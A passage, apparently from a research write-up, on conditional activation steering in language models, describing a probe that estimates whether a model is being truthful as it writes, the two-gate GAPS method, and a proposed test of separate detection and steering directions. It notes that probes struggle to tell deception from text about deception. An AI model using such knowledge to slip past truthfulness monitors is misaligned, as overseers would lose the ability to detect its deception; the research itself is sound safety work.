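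In later systems, the condition for steering depends on the model's current state as well as the prompt. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a probe estimates whether the model is being truthful as it writes, and the system adjusts the steering strength accordingly. This method comes closer to controlling a decision, but distinguishing deception from text about deception remains difficult.

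*GAPS* (2026) combines the two roles in single numbers of the activation vector, using what each number detects to decide whether to steer it. One gate checks whether the number separates the wanted concept from the unwanted one in training data. A second checks whether its current value looks more like the unwanted concept. The system steers only the numbers that pass both gates.

If *The Signs Were Always There* is right that the numbers useful for detecting a concept are almost entirely different from those useful for making a model write about it, the first gate selects the wrong numbers to change. Selecting them by their measured effects instead, while keeping the second gate as the detector, would test the use of separate directions for detection and steering more directly than conditional refusal has. The modified version should steer better. If it doesn't, the case for separate directions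 is weaker than the probe results suggest.
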